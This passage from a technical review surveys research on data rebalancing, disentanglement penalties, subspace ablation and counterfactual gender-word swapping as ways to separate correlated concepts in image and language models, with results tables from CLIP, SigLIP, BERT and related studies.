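Roth and colleagues changed the objective in a different way. They wanted the latents themselves to have a factorised support. For two latents, this means that the points fill a rectangle, however unevenly. Their penalty, called Hausdorff Factorized Support (HFS), measures how far a batch of latents is from doing so:

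d(Z) = Σᵢ<ⱼ max₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ min_z ‖(a, b) − (zᵢ, zⱼ)‖

For each pair of latents i and j, d(Z) combines every value of i in the batch with every value of j. It then measures the distance from each combination to the nearest one that occurs in the batch. The largest of these distances is the penalty for the pair, and d(Z) is the sum of the penalties for all pairs. Giving every image the same code would reduce d(Z) to zero, so the model must also reconstruct its images.

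Checking whether the latents fill a rectangle can reveal the right axes even if the factors aren't independent. Suppose two factors fill a square from −1 to 1. If each latent encodes one factor, the latents fill the same square and the penalty is zero, even if most of the data lie near one diagonal. If the model rotates the code by 45 degrees, the latents fill a diamond. Each corner of the rectangle around that diamond is at a distance of 1 from the nearest point in the diamond, so the penalty is 1. A VAE's usual penalty pushes the latents towards independence, which the model can achieve with correlated factors only by mixing them.

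Roth and colleagues check only pairs of latents because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors. As with the linear autoencoder, a dataset can contain every pair of values for three variables and still lack some three-way combinations. That never happened in these experiments, because the researchers correlated one, two or three pairs of factors, or one factor with all the others (a "shared confounder"), so any combination that became very rare contained at least one rare pair of values.

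Disentanglement scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how far each latent helps to predict only one factor. All tests used uncorrelated images. The table gives median scores for β-VAE with and without HFS.

| | Uncorrelated training data | One correlated pair | One pair, with HFS | Shared confounder | Shared confounder, with HFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 70.7 | 71.6 | 80.9 | 38.0 | 63.5 |
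| dSprites | 32.2 | 9.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | 25.6 | 20.5 | 28.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 |

HFS helped in every case. On MPI3D, results were best with the VAE's original penalty switched off, which suggests that forcing the latents to be independent was part of the problem. But the rectangle argument doesn't fully explain the gains. With one pair at σ = 0.1, or a confounder at σ = 0.2, the rare corners are practically empty and the data form a narrow band. A rotated code would fit a rectangle around that band quite well, so HFS should sometimes favour the wrong axes.

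HFS also helped when the correlations between factors changed from training to test data. In these tests, a predictor estimated the true factors from the latents of models trained on Shapes3D. HFS made little difference when the shift was small, but it improved the predictions by up to 28% when the shift was large. It helped more when the predictor had few labelled examples. On uncorrelated data, the relative improvement rose from 4% to 45% as the number of labels fell.

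HFS doesn't change the data, so its gains show that the objective affects how disentangled a code the network learns from the same correlated images. The columns without HFS are more informative about what would happen if a developer filled in the missing combinations. Under the shared confounder, training on uncorrelated data would raise the score from 38.0 to 70.7 on Shapes3D, from 11.4 to 32.2 on dSprites and from 11.8 to 25.6 on MPI3D. HFS achieved a smaller gain on all three. With only one correlated pair, changing the data helped more than HFS on dSprites and less on the other two. Using both was better than either alone, with β-VAE reaching 91.2 on Shapes3D and 49.9 on dSprites.

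Even when the factors were uncorrelated, plain β-VAE scored only about 32 on dSprites and 26 on MPI3D, so independence alone was not enough to give each factor its own latent.

### More combinations or more images

A developer can expand a text corpus with more of what it already contains or with combinations it lacks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh compared these two options for image classifiers in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to recognise two properties of an image, such as the colour and identity of a digit. If each property has n values, there are n² possible combinations. They trained the network on only k combinations for each value and tested it on the rest.

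When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy was 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. Training on four times as many images did not close the gap. This is a very hard test, however, because if every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, the network can use colour to identify both the colour and the digit without making any training errors, and more red 3s can't correct it. The result shows that more data cannot make up for perfect confounding, but it is weaker evidence about data in which exceptions are rare.

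The researchers then increased the share of combinations in the training data and examined the network's last layer. They measured how well they could reconstruct each activity vector by adding one vector for each property, for example one for "red" and one for "3". They also measured the angles between the vectors for different properties. The network went through roughly three stages:

| Share of combinations seen | Representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
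|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Properties hard to read even with a newly trained linear classifier | About chance |
| 25–75% | Properties readable, but the sum fits poorly | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | The sum explains over 80% of the variance, and the vectors are nearly at right angles | Above 90% on most datasets |

A developer who wants to remove a property needs the last stage. In the middle stage, a linear classifier can identify both properties, but the direction for "red" may differ from digit to digit, so projecting out one average direction would leave some of the colour information behind and could damage the digit information.

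Needing three-quarters of all combinations seems much more demanding than filling a few corners, which is enough for the linear autoencoder. This may be partly because a number such as size has two extremes and many values in between, whereas the classifier treats colours and digits as unordered classes. If each class has its own axis, every combination is a corner. Topics in a text corpus are more like colours than sizes in this respect.

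Large pretrained models have part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. They estimated a vector for each value from only two combinations containing it, then used the vectors to classify images with unseen combinations. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset, but no model did so on every property. Two combinations per value would have given perfect accuracy if the representation were perfectly additive and the vectors sufficiently independent. The researchers also found that many pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur together even in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images.

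*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, assumes that linear classifiers trained on any suitable subset of combinations label all the others correctly and agree on the probabilities. For yes-or-no properties, the researchers prove that the representation must then be a sum of one vector per property, and that changes in different properties must move it at right angles. A developer could project out one such property without affecting the others. The researchers acknowledge that requiring equal probabilities is an idealisation. They found this structure only in part in CLIP, DINO and a similar model, SigLIP, and models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations. The theorem does not show that training on more combinations will produce this structure.

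### Mixed units and separate subspaces

All of these studies found separation more easily in directions than in single units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared the two directly by looking for a matrix Q that would sort a layer's activity h into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. They tried three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, so it succeeds if each function has its own units. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the axes. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and slant them, within a limit on how much it distorts the activity.

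To test a block, the researchers set it to zero, transformed the activity back with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. Their measure, the double dissociation index, takes the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones. A negative result counts as zero. One set of networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue:

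| | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block removed | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block removed | 85% | 56% |
| Remaining block removed | 72% | 72% |

The smaller intended drop is 31 percentage points and the larger unintended one is about 4, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so removing the motion block almost eliminated the ability to judge motion. These results required a general invertible matrix. Choosing units, or rotating the activity first, gave an index close to zero. Yet the training data contained many combinations of the two signals, because the researchers had drawn both strengths at random from the same seven values.

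They also trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks and tried to separate two that had nothing in common: pointing away from a stimulus and deciding which of two stimuli was stronger.

| Activation function | Single units | Rotated subspaces | General linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Unlike tanh, softplus never outputs a negative number. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues would predict this contrast, because in that theory neurons become modular only if their activity is non-negative. Saha and colleagues did not set out to test it, however. Even after a search for the best assignment of units, tanh networks had an index of only 0.08.

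A flexible enough matrix might find two separate blocks in anything. To check this, the researchers looked in Swin-Base, a pretrained image model, for one subspace for an image's content and another for its artistic style. They tested the subspaces by retrieval, since images close together in the style subspace should share a style, and those close together in the content subspace should share content. With the invertible matrix, the style subspace was 16 times better than the content subspace at finding images of the same style, and the content subspace was 5 times better at finding the same content. When they shuffled the content and style labels before fitting the matrix, both ratios fell to about 1, which means no separation. In the motion and colour networks, shuffling the targets reduced the index from 0.26 to 0.01, and random matrices with the same amount of distortion did even worse.

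The method also failed, as it should have, when one task contained the other or both relied on the same main computation. In those cases, the index never exceeded about 0.05. The researchers also could not separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category, because the content determines the category. Virology and cell biology may be similarly inseparable wherever one depends on the other.

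Subspaces also separated information better than units did in language models. The researchers looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. No selection of units separated the two usefully, but general linear subspaces did. The syntax subspace was far better than the semantics subspace at retrieving sentences with the same grammar, and the semantics subspace was better at finding paraphrases. The researchers did not ablate anything in the image or language models, so the retrieval results show that the information lies in different subspaces, but not that deleting one would leave the model's other abilities intact. Even the retrieval result did not hold for ResNets, which showed little separation of content and style in any kind of subspace.

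When no unit can be deleted cleanly, a developer can still delete a subspace by multiplying the layer's activity by a fixed matrix. This matrix applies Q, sets the targeted block to zero, and applies the inverse of Q. The developer can keep it in the model as an extra step or, if the next operation is linear, merge it into that operation's weights. Like linear concept erasure, this method leaves the earlier weights in place, so it suits a model that stays on the developer's servers better than one whose weights are public.

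Finding a direction that predicts the variable is not enough to find the subspace. In the motion and colour networks, the best direction for each signal predicted its strength well, but projecting out that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The successful ablations removed about 15 of the 256 dimensions.

Using decorrelated data to find subspaces also takes less work than decorrelating the training data. Saha and colleagues kept the image models' original training data and fitted Q on a separate set in which they had rendered each of 800 scenes in each of 800 styles. For the language models, they used 3,900 pairs of paraphrases and had another model write a sentence with matching grammar for each pair. If subspaces like these can survive ablation in a language model, a developer might need balanced examples only to locate the targeted knowledge, and could leave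 the pretraining corpus unchanged.

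## Rebalancing image and text data for CLIP

The proposal is to rebalance the training data, although a small balanced dataset may be enough to find a subspace. The largest controlled test of resampling used CLIP, which matches images with captions using a separate encoder for each. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models, each on a billion image–caption pairs, with and without resampling. They wanted to stop the models from associating occupations with men or women, not to remove knowledge. But gender and occupation are correlated source variables, like virology and cell biology, and a developer could resample a text corpus in the same way.

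### How the algorithm balances the data

The algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each image–caption pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. The weights must approximately satisfy two conditions:

E[q(s − π)] = 0

E[q(s − π)y] = 0

Here s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, y is 1 if it involves a particular occupation and 0 otherwise, π is a target share, and E is the average over the dataset. The first condition makes women's share of the kept pairs equal to π. The second does the same within each occupation, so if 20% of all kept pairs involve a woman, 20% of the kept pairs about nurses must also involve a woman. Because s and y are both yes-or-no variables, this makes them independent. The same conditions apply to men, with their own target.

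Finding the best set of pairs to keep or discard outright is NP-hard, which is why M4 uses probabilities. Among the weights that satisfy the conditions, it looks for those closest to a uniform keeping rate, η. It goes through the data one pair at a time and maintains a "price" for violating each condition:

1. It works out from the pair's labels how keeping the pair would push each condition, and in which direction.
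2. It multiplies each push by the current price, subtracts the total from η, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the pair's weight.
3. It raises the prices of the conditions that the pair pushed further out of balance and lowers the others. A separate price keeps the average weight at η.

If the data so far have contained too many images of male pilots, the next one gets a low weight and the next image of a female pilot gets a high one. M4 only has to store the multipliers on its balance constraints, so it can handle billions of image-text pairs. Some earlier methods solved a linear program, which is impractical at that scale.

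The labels came from an image classifier and a keyword search of the captions. The researchers kept the two sets of labels separate and removed the correlations between all combinations of them. To show why, they made up eight examples in which gender and occupation have a correlation of about 0.6 in the images and −0.6 in the captions. If the labels are merged so that a variable counts as present whenever either source detects it, the correlation is exactly zero, although each encoder still receives correlated data.

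M4 kept 90% of the pairs, the highest rate at which the conditions could still be met. Discarding documents until the cells of the earlier two-by-two table are equal would leave only 20%. The difference is probably because few web images show a person in one of the chosen occupations. A developer would discard similarly little data if the two subjects were rare in the corpus, even if they were strongly correlated.

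A billion web images almost certainly include some male nurses and female pilots, so M4 reduced a correlation in data that already contained such combinations. According to the linear theory of Dorrell and colleagues, reducing the correlation would not by itself determine whether neurons are modular, though it could still change what the model predicts.

### Less bias, but the model still recognises gender

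The researchers measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one gender. To measure it, they gave the models 8,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that mostly show objects and animals, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "man" and "woman". Association bias is the difference in how strongly a model links an occupation to images of men and to images of women. Balancing reduced both, while training for longer on the original data did not reduce representation bias and made association bias worse.

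Representation bias depended mainly on the data used last, even if this was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended instead on the total share of training spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. The proposal is about associations between variables, so a short round of balanced training at the end may not be enough.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried balancing gender against about forty objects, such as briefcases, tools and computers, that might link it to occupations. A model might otherwise associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Compared with balancing on occupation alone, adding these proxies further reduced representation bias but made association bias worse. They suggest that the extra conditions competed with the original ones, and note that balancing an incomplete set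 of proxies can, in theory, strengthen the dependence it is meant to remove.

Balanced models could still recognise gender. When classifying photographs of people as "man" or "woman", they showed no statistically significant difference from the original models. A developer would want this result before removing either kind of knowledge, since balancing should separate gender from occupation without destroying either. But the researchers did not test whether the models represented gender in different units or directions from occupation, or try to ablate it. These tests matter because a model can make less biased predictions by changing how it combines the same entangled features.

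Later work supports the idea that co-occurrence causes much of the bias, though not all of it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of people in that dataset. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they took the images that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions, and calculated the share that showed women. A straight-line fit to these shares explained about 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, so the fit does not prove that rebalancing would remove that much bias. The rest may come from indirect associations, such as when a word does not appear with a particular gender itself but often occurs with another word that does.

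Their work also shows roughly how much effort labelling takes. They used three multimodal models to label three million detected people, selected 100,000 examples on which the models mostly agreed, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 97% accurate on held-out examples and labelled almost 200 million people. Race and ethnicity were harder to label, since human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier. A developer can automate labelling, but only if people broadly agree on what the label means.

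Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) later applied the same balancing technique to a larger model family in *SigLIP 2*, using a dataset of 10 billion images and training on 40 billion examples. In one model size, representation bias fell from 35.5% in the original SigLIP to 7.3%. That means the original matched about 85% of random images to "man" rather than "woman", while an unbiased model would do so for half. But the researchers also changed the languages in the training data and added several training objectives, so they cannot attribute the whole improvement to balancing.

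### Why classification improved and retrieval got worse

In the CLIP models trained on a billion pairs, balancing improved image classification on average but worsened retrieval, which is finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. This was mainly because M4 had removed many images of people, reducing the number of detected "adults" by about a quarter, rather than because of decorrelation itself. Most ImageNet pictures have no human-related label, while about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard retrieval benchmark, have captions that mention people. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead dropped images and captions with people at random, classification again improved and retrieval again got worse.

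A developer who balances virology against cell biology could make a similar mistake and reduce the total amount of biology in the corpus. A drop in biology scores would then be weak evidence about the effect of decorrelation. The right comparison is with a model trained on a corpus from which the same amount of biology was removed at random.

The drop in performance disappeared when the researchers filtered out poorly matched pairs and trained SigLIP on 10 billion examples. To measure association, the model is shown a photograph of a man and one of a woman and has to say which shows, for instance, a nurse. The table gives the difference between how often it picks the man and how often it picks the woman, for the occupation where that difference is largest. The first three rows each use a different set of photographs of people. COCO accuracy is the share of queries for which the right item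 is among the top five results.

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without extra training | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, finding the image | 73.4 | 73.7 |

The accuracy gains are small, with no sign of a loss. However, 72% to 88% of the association remained, so the conditions M4 imposed on the labels did not fully hold in the model's behaviour.

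### Two costs of reweighting

Balancing can make training less efficient and the model worse at predicting natural data. The table of 100 documents, with cells of 45, 5, 5 and 45, shows how large these effects can be.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight that makes two variables Y and Z independent: P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y,Z). This is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for documents in the common cells, and 0.25/0.05, or 5, for those in the rare ones. A few heavily weighted documents then dominate the training, and the effective sample size measures the result:

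(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / 277.8 = 36

An average over the 100 weighted documents is only about as reliable as an average over 36 equally weighted ones. Discarding documents until each cell has five would leave only 20 in total.

This drawback can be reduced. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a sampler that selects new data in each pass through the dataset. If a developer drew five new documents from each common cell every time, the model would eventually see nearly all of them. *MicroCLIP* (2026), a model for microscope images, instead limits each combination of cell structure and cell line to about 5,000 images. If a combination has n images, each is kept with probability min(1, 5,000/n). The rarest combinations also get rotated and reflected copies, which add examples but no new biological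 cells.

The second cost arises because correlations help a model to predict. Suppose a language model has to guess both subjects of a document from a title that gives no clue. The best guess assigns probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% to the four cells, with an average loss of 1.47 bits. A model that has learned the subjects as independent assigns 25% to each and loses 2 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the subjects:

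0.9 log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.53

The average extra loss is the same if the title reveals one subject and the model has to guess the other. If the text makes both subjects clear, there need not be any extra loss. A photograph of a pilot usually shows whether the pilot is a woman, which may be why the balanced SigLIP model did so well.

Partial balancing loses much less than full balancing. If a developer caps each cell at 20 documents, the table becomes 20, 5, 5 and 20, and its correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A model that learned these proportions would lose only 0.05 bits on the original data, a tenth of the loss from full independence, and the developer would keep 50 documents. Since all four cells contain documents both before and after the cap, the linear theory gives no reason to balance further, unless the developer also needs to stop people from inferring one subject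 from the other.

But learning the natural correlations also has disadvantages. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA, which combines CLIP with a language model, tends to answer "Yes" to questions about concepts that often occur together, even when the correct answer is "No."

Weights are also harder to calculate when examples contain many concepts, as captions do. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) compares two kinds of weights for fine-tuning an image generator. Weights based on concept frequency raised the success rate from 33% to 49%, while weights derived from the model raised it to 66%, so counting how often subjects occur may not be the best way to decide which documents need more weight.

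### Balanced labels can leave correlated content

Schrouff and colleagues tested what a network still encodes after its training data is balanced. They added red or blue noise to images of handwritten digits and trained networks to tell small digits from large ones. When colour and digit size were strongly correlated, a classifier trained on the network's penultimate layer could identify the colour almost perfectly, scoring 0.996. After balancing, it scored 0.486, about the same as guessing. The network apparently stopped encoding colour because colour no longer helped with the task.

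CLIP still recognised gender after balancing, presumably because it has to match captions that mention men and women. A language model similarly has to predict documents about both virology and cell biology, so balancing the two is unlikely to remove its knowledge of either.

Balancing failed in two variations of the digit task. In the first, the researchers balanced digit size against colour, but the images also contained a green cross whose position was correlated with both. Accuracy fell from 77% on the training distribution to 65% on images without these correlations. In the second, the noise was blue if the digit belonged to one class, if a hidden variable was 1, or both. The researchers balanced the digit against the hidden variable, but the colour was still predictive of the digit. On images without this link, the network's accuracy was 67% overall and zero for the worst combination.

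The second failure is a particular problem for text, because a passage on how a virus enters a cell depends on both subjects no matter how well the labels are balanced.

### Simple group balancing

Researchers had already studied balancing in smaller classifiers to improve accuracy on rare combinations. In the standard Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and most birds appear against their usual background. The four combinations of bird and background contain 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. Weighting the groups equally gives an effective sample size of about 652, and reducing every group to 56 images leaves 224, less than 5% of the data.

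Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these approaches on two image datasets and two text datasets. They measured accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% | 39 |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 33 |
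| Discarding from larger groups | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO, a more complicated method, gives more weight during training to whichever groups have the highest loss. Its lead came almost entirely from one of the text datasets. Discarding data made training much faster than reweighting and did as well, despite the smaller effective sample size. One reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training example whatever its weight, so reweighting may stop working if training goes on too long. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for linear classifiers, discarding data can help the worst group when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

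These networks were already pretrained, and the researchers balanced only the data for a narrow task. Discarding 95% of a pretraining corpus would remove far more of a model's general knowledge. Models with billions of training examples also train on each one only a few times, so they are less likely to memorise the data, which would make the weights irrelevant.

### Retraining only the last layer

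Rebalancing all the data may be unnecessary if the network learns the wanted feature anyway. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. A network trained with a 95% correlation had an accuracy of 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the background of the test images with plain grey, it reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer also relied on the background.

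The researchers therefore kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups were equally common. The average accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the original training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
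| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Accuracy improved on rare combinations but fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points on data with the natural proportions. This is another case in which ignoring a useful correlation lowers accuracy.

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain why they recognised the birds so well. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, using images with an easy feature in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. They could decode the harder feature accurately when its correlation with the easy one was 95% or 99%. At 100%, this still worked if the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck, which is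 much harder to recognise than the digit above it. So a few exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, much as a few documents can fill a corner in the linear autoencoder.

This weakens the case for rebalancing a whole corpus, at least if the goal is to make both variables readable. A developer could instead add some of the missing combinations and use a small balanced dataset after training to find each variable. But even readable variables can be hard to separate, because projecting out one damages the other if their directions overlap.

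Retraining the last layer doesn't remove anything from the earlier layers either, so anyone with the network's weights could train another last layer to recognise the background. The CLIP and group-balancing experiments measured predictions, and sometimes whether a variable was readable, but none deleted a variable and measured what else the network lost. A direct test would take fairly little compute. It would project gender out of CLIP models trained with and without balancing, then compare how well they still recognise occupations.

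## Swapping gendered words in pretraining text

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of documents, so it can supply combinations that resampling cannot. Language researchers have tested it mainly on gender, which English marks with a fairly small set of words that a program can swap. Like the CLIP researchers, they wanted to weaken stereotypes rather than remove knowledge, but swapping words is a direct way to break the link between gender and occupation.

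### A list of word pairs

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, define the method for a dataset D of inputs x and correct outputs y. If c is a program that changes the gender in a text, the augmented dataset is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

This method adds a copy of each example with the gender changed but the correct output kept the same. In the simplest version, a program has a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and replaces every listed word with its partner.

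A second version leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to somebody with a proper name, because "Queen Elizabeth" would otherwise become "King Elizabeth". It also uses parts of speech to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

Suppose 100 sentences mention a nurse, 90 of them with "she" and 10 with "he". Adding the swapped copies gives 100 sentences with each pronoun. The same happens for every other occupation, so pronouns and occupations become independent. But suppose the nurse is called Maria in the 90 sentences and John in the 10. The simple version balances the pronouns but leaves 180 sentences with Maria and 20 with John. The second version doesn't swap these sentences, so both names and pronouns stay correlated with the occupation.

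Lu and colleagues tried both versions on a small recurrent language model. Its training text had 36,718 sentences, about a fifth of which contained a gendered word. They measured bias as the average gap between an occupation's log-probability after a male opening, such as "He is a", and its log-probability after the matching female opening. They measured perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts unseen text, on text without any swaps.

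| Training text | Bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.054 | 83.4 |
| With swapped copies, names and grammar respected | 0.029 | 84.0 |
| With swapped copies, every listed word replaced | 0.008 | 83.6 |

Swapping did little harm to the model's performance, and the cruder version removed more of the bias. The researchers attributed that version's slightly better perplexity to chance. However, the test used the same kind of swap as the training data, so it couldn't detect stereotypes attached to names or other words not on the swap list. When the model was trained on the original text, bias grew as prediction error fell, as one would expect if the correlation helps the model predict.

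### BERT Large on swapped Wikipedia

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues used the method to pretrain BERT Large, a 334-million-parameter model that learns by filling in masked words. BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but the experiment is relevant here because it changed the pretraining text itself. They took English Wikipedia, added a swapped copy of each sentence that contained a listed word, and trained the model from scratch for a million steps. They compared it with the public version of BERT Large instead of retraining a baseline themselves, so other differences in training may account for part of the results.

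They used five measures of gender correlation. In the coreference test, the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a person described by occupation. The score is the correlation, across occupations, between how readily the model links "she" to an occupation and women's share of that occupation in the United States. In the sentence-similarity test, the model rates how similar "A man is walking" is to "A nurse is walking", then repeats this with "woman" in place of "man". The score is the correlation between the difference in ratings and women's share of the occupation.

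In the third measure, the model predicts people's occupations from their real biographies on the web. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the gap between the share of women and the share of men whose occupation the model predicted correctly. The score is the slope of the line relating this gap to the occupation's gender balance.

For the last two measures, the model fills in the blank in sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the researchers look at its top three answers. The score is the number of answers per sentence template that depend significantly on the person's gender. One measure refers to people by listed terms such as "the poetess", and the other uses first names.

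| | Public BERT Large | Trained on swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, correlation | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| Sentence similarity, correlation | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.21 |
| Biographies, slope | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| Gendered answers, listed terms | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Gendered answers, first names | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Coreference, accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Sentence similarity, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 |
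| Biographies, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The association with listed terms practically disappeared. When the researchers assigned words to random groups instead of genders, they also got scores of 0.0 or 0.1. But the association with first names, which they hadn't swapped, hardly changed. The biography score didn't improve either, though this is weaker evidence because the researchers found labelling errors in the biographies, and a model could perform equally well for men and women on this task while still encoding differences in how people describe them.

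Accuracy changed by at most 0.01. But none of the three accuracy scores measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, where losing a useful correlation should reduce performance the most, as it did in the reweighting example.

The researchers also tried training the public model further on the swapped sentences alone. This changed the scores more but sometimes reversed the stereotype, replacing the old correlation with a new one. In another experiment, they left the text unchanged and raised dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The score for first names fell from 3.4 to 0.7, but coreference accuracy also fell, to 0.88. Neither dropout nor swapping reduced the first-name score in ALBERT Large, a smaller relative of BERT. Because dropout can lower a score without any change to the text, a low score on one of these measures is not enough to show that the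 training data are decorrelated.

### Cues outside the list

Webster and colleagues tested whether swapping helps with words outside the list by further training a version of BERT Large on text in which they had replaced only names beginning with A to M. They also kept the original sentences. The replacement name had the same gender association as the original, the opposite one or a random one. The table gives the number of gendered answers per template.

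| Replacement name | Names A–M | Names N–Z | Listed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Opposite gender | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Random replacement lowered the score by 69% for the names it covered and by 20% for the others. The researchers conclude that the method weakens links between contexts and a general concept of gender, not just the individual names. It may do so to some extent, but the table doesn't fit this explanation well. Replacing names with others of the same gender can't decorrelate gender from anything, yet it accounts for about half of the improvement on names A to M. If each original sentence has one copy, opposite-gender names should also remove the dependence completely and random names should remove only half of it, but random names worked much better.

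Changes made in pretraining also have to survive fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a narrower task. When Webster and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentence similarity, the gender correlation rose with accuracy, but it stayed lower in the model trained on swapped text than in public BERT. This was still true when they froze most of the 24 layers, and the model remained as accurate as public BERT. Cloud and colleagues used a harsher test, retraining on a forget set.

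Readers can infer a person's gender from a name, a pronoun, a title or the school they went to. Swapping only some of these cues leaves the others correlated with occupation. It may also split gender into several variables. A sentence that calls Maria "he" gives the name and the pronoun different genders, and a corpus with many such sentences contains every combination of the two. In the linear theory of Dorrell and colleagues, having all these combinations in the data favours separate neurons for each variable, so a network might encode the gender of names and the gender of pronouns in different places. A developer who used pronouns to locate gender, then ablated what they found, could miss the part that depends on names.

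A subject like virology has far more cues than gender does. Replacing the word "virus" throughout a chapter would not hide its subject, because other terms, such as "capsid" (a virus's protein shell), would still reveal it to anyone who knew them.

### Rewriting whole passages

Word lists also produce mistakes. "Black" may describe a person or a car. One swapping program tested in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". Qian and colleagues instead trained a language model to do the rewriting. It receives a passage, a word in the passage and a new gender, race or age, and changes every name, pronoun and noun that refers to the same person as that word. For its training data, 524 crowdworkers rewrote 98,583 passages over five months.

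Once trained, the rewriter could process a whole corpus without further human help. The researchers used it on two versions of the training text for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, 16 and 160 gigabytes in size. The rewriter changed one reference to a person in each stretch of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers pretrained a model called FairBERTa on the rewritten text. Its average score on six language tasks was slightly higher than RoBERTa's at both sizes, so the rewriting did not visibly hurt performance.

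The reduction in bias was uneven. One benchmark, HolisticBias, gives the percentage of comparisons between descriptions of people in which the model's probabilities differ significantly:

| | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |

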